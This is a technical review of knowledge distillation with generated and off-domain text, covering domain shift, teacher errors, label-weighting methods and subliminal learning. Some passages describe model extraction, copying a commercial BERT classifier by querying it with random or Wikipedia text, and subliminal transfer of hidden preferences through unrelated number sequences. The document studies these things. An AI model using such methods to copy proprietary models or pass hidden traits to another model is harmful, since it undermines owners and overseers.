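| Generator | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
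| None | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 95.5 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 95.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 63.7 | 82.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 95.3 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 65.1 | 83.4 |

The smallest generator provided about 70% of the average gain. Generator size made no difference on SST-2 or RTE. On CoLA, only the largest model's text clearly helped, perhaps because the smaller models could not imitate the unusual sentences that linguists write. The standard error for CoLA is about half a point, so even this difference is uncertain.

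How well a generator fits the task's text may be a better guide to its usefulness than its size. Tang and colleagues measured fit in bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each character of held-out text. A lower value means a better fit. GPT-2 had half as many parameters as Transformer-XL, but it needed fewer bits and its text trained the better student on all four tasks.

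However, the difference in bits did not predict the difference in the students' scores. On MRPC, GPT-2 needed 1.3 bits and Transformer-XL 2.5, yet the students' F1 scores differed by only 0.4 points. On CoLA, the generators needed 1.1 and 1.2 bits, but the students were 3.5 points apart. GPT-2 was also trained on web pages and Transformer-XL on Wikipedia, which may have mattered more for some tasks than for others.

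In Lee and colleagues' comparison of six generators, the smallest did best. With requests from Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters, the safety classifier reached a mean AUPRC of 0.836. With requests from the other five, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, it reached 0.812 to 0.822. The generators also differ in their training, so this does not mean that smaller ones are better. The headline gain of 0.040 calls for some caution because it comes from the best of the six. The other five raised AUPRC by 0.016 to 0.026 compared with using no generated text, and one of them did slightly worse than simple word edits.

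He and colleagues found that exposure to text in the task's style improved a GPT-2 classifier only when the text was labelled. The ordinary GPT-2 averaged 80.9 on GLUE. A version that they had first fine-tuned on the task's unlabelled inputs averaged only 78.8, mostly because its CoLA score fell from 54.8 to 40.9. When they instead used that version to write new text, labelled the text and trained the ordinary GPT-2 classifier on it, the average rose to 81.5.

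### How much text to generate

A few hundred generated texts can give a student most of the accuracy it would get from distillation on real text. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues trained students for the ten-topic Yahoo task on generated questions alone. With 500 questions, or 50 per topic, the student reached 60% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for distillation on the 1,000 real questions. Accuracy kept rising up to 25,000 generated questions, the largest number they tried. The method still needed the real questions, though, because the teacher and the generator had both trained on all 1,000.

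The gains tend to shrink as more text is generated. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of generated requests from 20,000 to 100,000, the largest number gave the best AUPRC, but each increase helped less than the one before. They suspect that later requests repeated earlier ones, and suggest showing the generator its previous output so that it writes something new.

He et al. found in experiments with generated images that the useful amount of generated data also depends on the student. They measured the error rates of three classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training images.

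| Generated images | VGG19 | ResNet110 | WRN28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.62% | 5.85% | 3.87% |
| 50,000 | 5.97% | 5.13% | 3.75% |
| 250,000 | 5.80% | 5.11% | 3.25% |
| 500,000 | 5.65% | 5.10% | 3.23% |

ResNet110 got almost all of its benefit from the first 50,000 images. WRN28-10, the largest and most accurate of the three, got most of its benefit from the next 200,000. VGG19, the smallest, was still improving at the end. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed multiple of the real data to decide how much text to add, and has to add it in steps until the validation score stops rising.

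More text can help even when it is no more varied. Tamber and colleagues generated six types of query, including questions, titles and keywords. Mixing the types, with the same total number of queries as a single type, gave a mean score of 63.0 over six tests, compared with 63.7 for the best single type. Using all the queries from all six types raised the mean to 64.5. Their results therefore support their recommendation to generate several types mainly because doing so produces more queries.

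Extra text is less useful when the teacher's labels are poor, because more text does not correct the teacher's consistent mistakes. Li and colleagues had LLaMA assign hard labels to real unlabelled text, and it was right on only 56 to 76% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Training on all the text was no better on average than training on a random selection of it. On medical sentences, for example, the student scored 69.0% with all the text and 70.4% with the random selection.

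Wu and colleagues' request classifier agreed with its teacher more often after they added a small amount of generated text to the training data, but the size of the benefit is unknown. A student trained on public software-engineering requests agreed with the teacher 62.82% of the time. With 1,000 added generated examples that covered all 60 task categories, agreement was 69.5%. The later student was tested on 200 requests, and 62.82% is not a possible share of 200, so the two students were probably tested on different sets. A gain is plausible because software requests alone would provide little information about many of the 60 categories.

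Generated text can also make a good student worse. Wu and colleagues compared two training schedules, starting both runs from a student that agreed with the teacher on 153 of 200 requests. Further training on 2,218 generated examples lowered agreement to 143 in one run, but not in the run with the gentler schedule. The drop of ten requests may be partly due to chance.

### Combining generated and real examples

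When generated examples far outnumber real ones, the real ones may have too little influence on the student. To counter this, He et al. gave each real example ten times the weight of a generated one. Another option is to train on the generated text first and finish with the real data.

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) tests the second option on language models that translate, summarise and answer science questions. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote new inputs from a few real examples. Mixing these with the real data improved the students only a little. The paper attributes this to noisy synthetic examples diluting the better supervision from real ones. It proposes training the student on the synthetic examples alone as a warm-up, then distilling the teacher on the real data.

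Aperstein and Apartsin found something similar when classifying the sentiment of course reviews, although their labels came from the generator's prompts. Training on synthetic reviews alone recovered about 52% of the performance of a model trained on real student feedback. Training on synthetic reviews and then on real feedback did as well as real feedback alone, or slightly better. Because training on real data last can correct mistakes learned from synthetic data, this order is most useful when the developer has some reliable human labels but doubts the quality of the generated examples. With a good teacher, mixing real and synthetic data may work just as well, and He and colleagues' 2.8-point gain came from such a mixture.

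## What happens when the inputs leave the task's domain

A student can do badly on real text even if every label it trained on was correct. Suppose a very small student relies on single words and can't take a review's topic into account. "Long" is usually a complaint in film reviews, but in phone reviews it often describes the battery. For reviews containing "long", the teacher correctly gives "positive" a probability of 0.20 if they are about films and 0.80 if they are about phones. The student has to give all of these reviews the same probability, so it learns the average. If 90% of the training reviews containing "long" are about phones, that average is 0.74, and the student gets most of these film reviews wrong. If all of them are about films, the student learns the teacher's 0.20.

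A larger student could learn both meanings of "long", and the mix of topics would matter much less. A small student can't match the teacher on all text, so it fits the text it trains on. Fakoor and colleagues point out that it only has to match the teacher on average over real inputs.

In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020) distilled a 12-layer BERT classifier into six-layer and four-layer students, using either the real training data or random words.

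| Student | Transfer set | AG News | DBPedia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Real data | 94.1 | 99.3 | 87.0 |
| Six layers | Random words | 85.4 | 93.9 | 77.1 |
| Four layers | Real data | 93.8 | 99.3 | 85.9 |
| Four layers | Random words | 78.5 | 77.3 | 67.6 |

On real data, the two students scored within about a point of each other. Switching to random words lowered the six-layer student's score by 5 to 10 points and the four-layer student's by 15 to 22. This fits the capacity argument, but the students may have been initialized with weights copied from the teacher, in which case the six-layer student also started with more of those weights.

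### A bound on the cost

Let $p$ be the distribution of real texts and $q$ the distribution of synthetic ones, and suppose the student's loss $\ell(x)$ on any text is between 0 and $M$. If the teacher is right everywhere, the student's average losses on the two distributions, $R_p$ and $R_q$, differ only because the texts differ:

$$R_p - R_q = \sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; M\sum_{x:\,p(x)>q(x)} \big(p(x)-q(x)\big) = M\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

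The inequality holds because texts that are more common in the synthetic data than in the real data can only lower the sum, and the loss on the others is at most $M$. The last sum is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. It is half the distance in Fakoor and colleagues' bound, so this version is tighter. The bound doesn't apply to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, but it does apply to the error rate, where $M = 1$. If the total variation distance is 0.20, a student that is wrong on 5% of synthetic texts is wrong on at most 25% of real ones.

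The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which the student fails on every text that is more common in real use than in the generated text and makes no mistakes on the rest. The distance also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task. If every generated review ended with a full stop and no real one did, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, even though the difference would not affect a student that ignored punctuation.

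In an extreme example, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained a copy of a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. Their training questions were words picked at random from a Wikipedia passage, with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end. A classifier could tell the synthetic data from the real data 98.8% of the time. With equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, so the distance here was about 0.98 or more. At that distance, the bound allows the copy to fail almost completely on real questions, but its answers overlapped with the original model's more on real questions (86.6 out of 100) than on new scrambled ones (59.2).

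### Teachers on unfamiliar text

The bound also assumes a reliable teacher, but a teacher may be unreliable on text unlike its own training data. According to He and colleagues, synthetic data are a poor substitute for real data if the generated text is far from real text or if the model that labels it is far from the best possible classifier.

A classifier has to divide all its probability among the task's classes, even for text that belongs to none of them. Krishna and colleagues' sentiment teacher assigned "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973" a 98.59% probability of being positive. Another of their teachers assigned a 99.89% probability that one string of random words contradicted another.

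In one experiment, five question-answering teachers differed only in their random seed. The overlap between their answers averaged 90.4 on real questions outside the training set, but 53.0 on scrambled questions about Wikipedia passages and 41.2 when the passages were also random words. Much of what a student learns from text like this therefore depends on its teacher's random seed.

Students learned more from questions that the five teachers agreed on than from the same number of questions picked at random. A developer can therefore fine-tune several teachers and keep only the generated texts that they label the same way. But the agreed answers may not make sense to people. Three annotators gave exactly the teachers' answer to only 22 or 23% of the nonsensical questions that all five teachers agreed on. On real questions, the annotators matched the correct answer 77% of the time.

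### What students learn from off-domain text

Students can nevertheless learn a lot from text unrelated to the task. Krishna and colleagues tested whether someone could copy a commercial classifier just by sending it inputs. They used BERT-large as both teacher and student, and sent the teacher as many inputs as its training set contained. The inputs were based on either Wikipedia text or random words. The tasks were SST-2; SQuAD, the question-answering task above; MNLI, in which one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. For MNLI, they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first.

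| Task | Teacher | Student, Wikipedia | Student, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| MNLI | 85.8 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| BoolQ | 76.1 | 66.8 | Training failed |

The teacher and student have the same design, so the teacher's score shows what that design can achieve with real labelled data. Students trained on Wikipedia text scored only 1.7 points below the teacher on SST-2, but 8.0 points below on MNLI and 9.3 below on BoolQ, where always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%.

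Off-domain text is also less efficient. With a tenth as many inputs, the SST-2 scores were 90.4 for real data, 89.6 for Wikipedia and 75.9 for random words. On MNLI, the score with Wikipedia text peaked at 79.7 with five times as many inputs as the original training set, and was slightly lower with ten times as many.

These students were large and had learned English in pretraining. Krishna and colleagues also trained a network with 1.3 million parameters and no pretraining apart from its word vectors. It scored 79.5 on SQuAD when trained on real questions labelled by the teacher and 58.9 when trained on Wikipedia text, a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT-large. Size and pretraining changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but a developer training a small student from scratch should expect the larger loss.

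In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing*, Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT student with 11 million parameters from a BERT-large teacher. They assumed that the developer has the teacher but none of its training data, for example because the data are patient records. One of their six tasks, QQP, is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They took sentences from Wikipedia and used simple rules to turn them into pairs.

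| Task | Teacher | Student, real labelled data | Student, Wikipedia | Student, Wikipedia plus adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| MRPC | 87.1 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| QNLI | 91.5 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| MNLI | 86.6 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| QQP | 89.9 | 83.7 | 70.0 | 72.2 |

The student trained on Wikipedia text scored lower than the one trained on real task inputs, by 2.5 points on SST-2 and RTE and by 13 to 14 on MNLI and QQP. These gaps probably understate the value of real inputs, because the student that had them learned from human labels without a teacher and had only a quarter as many examples.

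To make the adversarial text, Rashid and colleagues trained a generator to produce inputs that stayed close to the Wikipedia text but on which the student and teacher disagreed. The generated text was nonsense, but it raised all six scores, even when it replaced half of the Wikipedia text instead of adding to it. Without the requirement to stay close to Wikipedia, the generator just repeated common words, and the MNLI score fell to 56.3.

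Rashid and colleagues also tried GPT-2 as the source of general text. It did no better than Wikipedia, scoring 83.1 against 83.2 on SST-2 and 60.0 against 60.2 on MNLI, so a language model's fluency alone didn't help. In the earlier experiments, GPT-2 had first trained on the task's own inputs. Tang and colleagues' grammaticality student scored more than twice as high with the text this GPT-2 generated as with film-review sentences. Later work without access to the original data also used text closer to the task's domain. For example, *Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer* (2023) describes a method that steers a language model towards suitable topics.

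How evenly a teacher spreads substitute inputs across its classes can help predict whether they will work for training a student. Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, tried many substitutes for a teacher's training images. With a teacher that sorts photographs into ten everyday classes, the student reached 96.0% accuracy when trained on the original images, 94.0% on abstract computer-generated patterns, and 11.4%, hardly better than guessing, on real photographs of aircraft. The teacher had put the patterns into all ten classes fairly evenly but most of the aircraft into very few.

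When the teacher distinguished between aircraft models, the same kind of patterns gave only 69.2%, compared with 89.6% for the original images. As with the text tasks, off-domain inputs worked better for broad distinctions than for fine ones.

Frank and Davis recommend inputs that the teacher assigns to the classes in equal numbers. Counting the teacher's answers before training is an easy way to check this, but if some classes are rare in the task, a developer should compare the counts with the real proportions rather than with an equal split.

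### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested whether enough extra inputs can make a student match its teacher everywhere. They succeeded with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 digits, and a student of the same design trained on the teacher's predictions for hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters. The two chose the same class for more than 99% of test digits.

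For a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, adding images from a generator raised the student's agreement with the teacher on test images, but agreement stayed below 80% even with the most images tried. In another test with the same photographs, replacing some inputs with random noise or adding photographs of house numbers lowered both agreement and accuracy.

The low agreement came from training rather than limited capacity. The student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have become an exact copy, but training didn't find that solution. With 50,000 generated images in the transfer set, the student agreed with the teacher on only 95% of the images it was training on. In a simpler test with a smaller network, training agreement rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to only 83% after 5,000. When the student started close enough to the teacher's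 final weights, agreement was nearly perfect.

In practice, how closely a student can match its teacher is limited by what training can achieve, which may be well below what the student's size allows. More varied inputs give the student more information about the teacher but also make the teacher harder to match.

Text classifiers had the same problem. An LSTM distilled from another LSTM of the same design agreed with its teacher on 86.5% of IMDb reviews. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher, at 80.4% against 79.4%, so some of the disagreements were improvements.

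Higher agreement with the teacher is more useful when the teacher is clearly better than the student. When Stanton and colleagues used the pooled predictions of three networks as the teacher, adding generated images raised agreement and slightly improved the student's accuracy.

Distillation can help even when the student matches the teacher imperfectly. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that its benefit over training on labels is largest when the student has much less data than the teacher had. Distillation raised a student's accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8% when the student had a tenth of the teacher's photographs, but by only 2.1 points when it had all of them.

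### A request router on differently phrased requests

A student's agreement with its teacher can depend greatly on the test set. The deployed version of Wu and colleagues' 60-class request classifier chose the same class as its teacher for 153 of 200 test requests (76.5%). On 300 requests that people wrote for the same 60 classes, agreement was 39.0%.

The standard error is about 3 points for each figure, so a difference of 37.5 points can't be due to chance. The difference is also surprising because the hand-written requests were very likely in the student's training data, which should have raised the score. Wu and colleagues checked that the class names matched, and think the main cause is that people phrased their requests differently from the software-engineering and synthetic requests that dominated the training data. The student was often close, with the teacher's choice among its top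 eight classes 84.3% of the time.

Poor teacher labels could also be part of the problem. The student matched the human label on only 19.0% of the hand-written requests, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often the teacher did.

Agreement was 62.5% on 40 new software requests. With so few requests, the standard error is almost 8 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from large to almost zero.

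Further training on 2,218 synthetic requests did not clearly help. The two runs described earlier ended at 71.5% and 77.5%, neither clearly different from the original 76.5%. Wu and colleagues compared several versions of the student on the same 200 requests, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. The likely problems they list include duplicates, unreliable labels, the mismatch between data sources and, in earlier runs, truncated targets.

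### Detecting the problem

The most direct way to check whether the training inputs have left the task's domain is to test the student on human-labeled real text that was not used in training. Held-out generated text can't replace real text because it has the same peculiarities as the training set. If the student does well on generated text and badly on real text, the training inputs have probably left the domain.

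Real text from a single source may not be enough either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that separate AI-written from human-written text. The classifiers did worse on new topics and generators, by an amount that their scores on familiar sources did not reveal, and training on more sources did not fully solve the problem. A developer should therefore test on every important source, and repeat the test with recent text once the classifier is in use.

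Sample size matters as well. At 76.5% agreement, 200 texts give a standard error of 3 points and 1,000 texts give 1.3.

A second test needs no labels. The developer trains a classifier to separate real inputs from synthetic ones, using equal numbers of each, and measures its accuracy on texts it hasn't trained on. An accuracy near 50% means this classifier can't distinguish the two, although a better one might. An accuracy of 95% means the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions is at least about 0.90.

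Text from current language models can differ a lot from what people write. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had 24 models simulate chatbot users and compared descriptions of how the simulated and real users behaved. All 24 differed from the real users far more than a second set of real users did.

A large difference may be irrelevant to the task, so it doesn't prove that the student will do badly. Finding out what the difference is is more useful. Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users appeared in each. The generator should produce more from the groups that are common in real use but rare in the synthetic data. Combining simulators that behave differently also brought the mix closer to that of real users.

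The result depends on what the comparison measures. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the gap between simulated and real users appeared small because both had the same goals and used similar words. A comparison based mainly on topic could likewise miss a change in phrasing like the one that may have affected Wu and colleagues' student model.

The third test measures agreement with the teacher separately for each kind of real input, grouped by source, topic, length or class, for example. Suppose 90% of requests come from software tools and 10% from people typing freely. If agreement is 80% on the first group and 39% on the second, overall agreement is 76%, and a developer who looks only at that figure would miss the problem. The developer can also group texts by how confidently the real-versus-synthetic classifier classified them as real.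 If agreement falls as that confidence rises, the student is probably weakest on the kinds of text missing from its training set.

Agreement figures also need a baseline. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues therefore recommend distilling a second student from a different teacher and measuring how often it agrees with the first teacher. In many of their tests, the second student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the student trained to imitate that teacher did.

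## What the student inherits from its teacher

Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of the generated film reviews. If it makes these mistakes at random, a student that treats similar reviews alike can still learn the correct label from the majority. With three similar reviews, most of the labels are wrong only 2.8% of the time, and with eleven, only 0.03%.

Now suppose the 10% are all the sarcastic reviews, and the teacher mislabels every one because it goes by their literal meaning. A student trained on a handful of them may not learn any pattern, but a student trained on thousands will also learn to label sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning.

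A student can inherit biases against groups of people in the same way. If a safety teacher flags harmless messages in one dialect three times as often as in another, a student that can recognise the dialect will learn the same bias. Before labelling 100,000 texts, a developer can check for this by writing the same messages in both dialects and comparing the teacher's probabilities.

Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, describe the problem in terms of the loss. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the teacher mislabels text $x$, and let $\ell_{\text{right}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ be the student's losses on the correct label and on the teacher's wrong one. As the number of teacher-labelled texts grows, the average training loss approaches

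$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{right}}] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(x)\,(\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}})\big].$$

The first term is the loss the developer wants to minimise. The second is a bias that more training text does not remove. Random mistakes also bias the loss, but if they are equally common in both classes, they don't change which student is best. For the sarcastic reviews, $p(x)$ is 1, so only $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is left, and the student with the lowest loss gets all of them wrong.

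### Why students don't copy every mistake

Adding real labelled examples to the synthetic text doesn't necessarily stop a student from copying its teacher. He and colleagues point out that if the teacher already has the lowest possible loss on the real examples, copying it minimises both parts of the combined loss.

Developers usually stop training a teacher when its score on held-out data stops improving, before it has fitted the real labels as closely as it could. The student can then lower its loss on the real examples by making different predictions from the teacher, while the synthetic examples keep its predictions from differing too much.

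How much the real labels correct the teacher's mistakes depends on their weight and on which texts they cover. Suppose sarcastic reviews are equally common in the real and generated text, people label them "negative", and the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.97. If the real examples have 20% of the weight, the ideal student gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 and repeats the teacher's mistake. At 50%, the probability falls to 0.485, just low enough to avoid the mistake. If the real examples include no sarcastic reviews, they provide no direct correction at any weight.

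The student's limitations can also filter out some of the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher mislabels favourable reviews that mention one actor. If the student can't distinguish those reviews from other favourable reviews, it treats them all alike, and most of them have the right label. The teacher's consistent error then acts much like random noise in the student's training data. These limitations also cause new mistakes, so they help only if they remove more errors than they add.

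### Students that beat their teachers

In He and colleagues' self-training experiments, each student became the teacher for the next round. The average GLUE score rose from 86.2 to 87.2 after one round and 87.4 after two, and did not change after a third. When the student instead trained on the teacher's predictions for the original texts, the average was 86.5, so most of the first round's gain came from the generated text. Later rounds added no new human labels, which may be why the gains stopped. The much smaller DistilRoBERTa never matched its RoBERTa-large teacher.

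A student can also beat a language model that has only a few examples in its prompt. When Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa on LLaMA's hard labels for real text, the student was more accurate than LLaMA on four of five datasets, even when they did not select among the texts. On tweets labelled by emotion, LLaMA scored 59.3% and the student 64.6%. On biographies labelled by occupation, the student led by only 0.1 points. LLaMA classified each text separately, whereas the student learned from thousands of labels at once and could average out some of their errors.

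Teachers trained on few examples are also easy to outperform. In *SLaM*, Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on 2% of a dataset of celebrity photographs and had it label most of the rest. The teacher's accuracy was 86.2% and its student's was 90.0%. The paper reports each student's best test accuracy over all passes through the data, which slightly overstates how accurate the students would be in use.

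Lee and colleagues' safety classifier had a higher mean AUPRC than its teacher even when trained without the generated requests, but its lead looks less general in the individual benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Student, real data only | Student, with generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
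| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |

Almost all of the student's lead over the teacher comes from ToxicChat. On the other three benchmarks, the teacher averages 0.867 and the student 0.863. The teacher's definition of harm may differ from ToxicChat's, since an older version of the same model scored 0.700 on ToxicChat in Lee and colleagues' tests. The student also trained on WildGuardMix's own labels, so it had information that didn't come from the teacher.

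### Discounting doubtful labels

If some of the teacher's labels are more reliable than others, the student can give the doubtful ones less influence. Iliopoulos and colleagues multiply the loss on each teacher-labelled example by

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + p(x)\left(\dfrac{\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{\ell_{\text{right}}} - 1\right)}.$$

Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, so its loss is 0.22 on the correct label and 1.61 on the wrong one. The weight is 0.62 if the teacher has a 10% chance of being wrong, and 0.29 if the chance is 40%. These weights remove the bias because the weighted loss, averaged over the teacher's possible labels, equals the loss on the correct label.

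The developer doesn't know the teacher's error rate $p(x)$ or the ratio of the losses, so the method estimates them from a small set of correctly labelled examples that the teacher hasn't trained on. For each new example, it finds the labelled examples on which the teacher's and student's confidence levels are closest to their levels on the new one, then averages the teacher's error rate and the loss ratio over them. When Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated the weights once, before training on the teacher's labels, accuracy on five image tasks rose by about 0.1 to 0.8 points.

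SLaM, short for student-label mixing, changes the student's prediction instead of the weight. With two classes, if the teacher is right with probability $\alpha(x)$ and the student gives "positive" a probability $q$, the loss compares the teacher's label with

$$q' = \alpha(x)\,q + (1-\alpha(x))(1-q).$$

Suppose a certain kind of review is always positive, but the teacher labels it "positive" only 80% of the time. An ordinary student trained on these hard labels learns to predict "positive" with probability 0.80. With SLaM, $q'$ is 0.80 when $q$ is 1, so the student can predict "positive" with full confidence and still fit the teacher's labels. For tasks with many classes, SLaM assumes that the correct class is among the teacher's top few even when its first choice is wrong.

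SLaM estimates the teacher's accuracy, $\alpha(x)$, from the difference between the teacher's two highest probabilities. It fits a curve to a small labelled set, constrained so that the estimated accuracy never falls as the difference grows. Kontonis and colleagues compared SLaM with the weighting method on ImageNet, varying the share of images with human labels. They used another 10,000 labelled images to estimate the teacher's reliability.

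| Share with human labels | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Weighted distillation | SLaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| 10% | 53.0 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| 20% | 63.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

SLaM gained 6.4 points with the worst teacher and nothing with the best. This is expected, because the method is identical to ordinary distillation when the teacher is always right. Kontonis and colleagues found a similar pattern on photographs in 100 classes, where the gain fell from 4.8 points to 0.5 as the teacher improved.

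Both methods depend on the teacher being less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the teacher labels 90% of reviews correctly but gets every sarcastic one wrong, and is highly confident about all of them. SLaM then sets $\alpha(x)$ to 0.9 for every review, and the student still learns to take sarcasm literally. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate accuracy estimate for sarcastic reviews, which requires knowing about the problem.

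Li and colleagues' method, LLKD, selects texts as well as weighting them. At each training step, it keeps the texts on which the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. Its thresholds follow running averages, overall and for each class, so the selection changes as the student learns. The table shows accuracy without the optional extra weighting, and the last column gives the share of training examples used, counting repeats.

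| Dataset | LLaMA teacher | Student, all texts | Student, selected texts | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical sentences | 67.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 3.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 33.8% |
| Emotions in tweets | 59.3 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 24.2% |
| Scientific papers | 56.0 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 33.6% |
| Biographies | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 10.2% |

Selection helped on every dataset, most of all on medical sentences. It doesn't reduce the number of calls to the teacher, because the teacher must label a text before the method can measure its confidence. Li and colleagues also tried Gemma as the teacher for scientific papers. Gemma was 3.5 points more accurate than LLaMA, but the student trained on selected texts scored 62.8%, almost the same as with LLaMA.

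Selecting texts in this way could make confident errors worse. For example, the method would keep a sarcastic review that the teacher confidently mislabels if the student is unsure about it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such cases were too rare to outweigh the benefit on their datasets. They did not compare LLKD with SLaM or weighted distillation, and they used only real text, so it is unclear which method would work best on generated text.

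### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits through outputs that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a language model with a preference for a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

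Cloud and colleagues also devised a simpler version with handwritten digits:

1. Build a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that have no meaning, and give it random starting weights.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, to classify digits. The training ignores the spare outputs, but they change anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs.
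3. Train a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did.
4. Test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

The student trains without any digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, yet it learns to classify digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment 100 times. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

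The shared starting weights explain how this is possible. Let $\theta$ be the student's weights and $\theta_T$ the teacher's. If the two are close, their spare outputs differ by about $J(\theta_T-\theta)$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the spare outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J(\theta_T-\theta)$, so

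$$(\theta_T-\theta)\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J(\theta_T-\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A small enough step therefore never takes the student further from the teacher, and usually brings it closer. The teacher's weights moved away from the shared starting point as it learned to classify digits, so the student picks up some of that ability. If the two networks start from different weights, they are too far apart for this argument to apply. In Li, Ying and colleagues' version, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher reached 75.2%, compared with 9.5% for one with different starting weights.

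Each step has a tiny effect on digit classification. Kitkana and Arora measured how closely the student's updates aligned with those that would improve it. The average was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they removed the part of the updates that pointed in the improving direction, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

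It is less clear whether language models also need shared starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, because the student needs the same internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a change in its output. The mechanism may also differ from the one in digit networks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer in language models to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity, but in a similar test with the digit network, the student performed close to chance.

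Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between language models that did not share starting weights. They first used hard labels, training students on numbers written by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

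With soft labels, the advantage of basing the teacher and student on the same model largely disappeared. The students wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher based on its own model.

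The soft labels included the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which helps explain this transfer. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed those names from the loss, using only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, transfer within the same model fell sharply. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, it almost disappeared in one direction.

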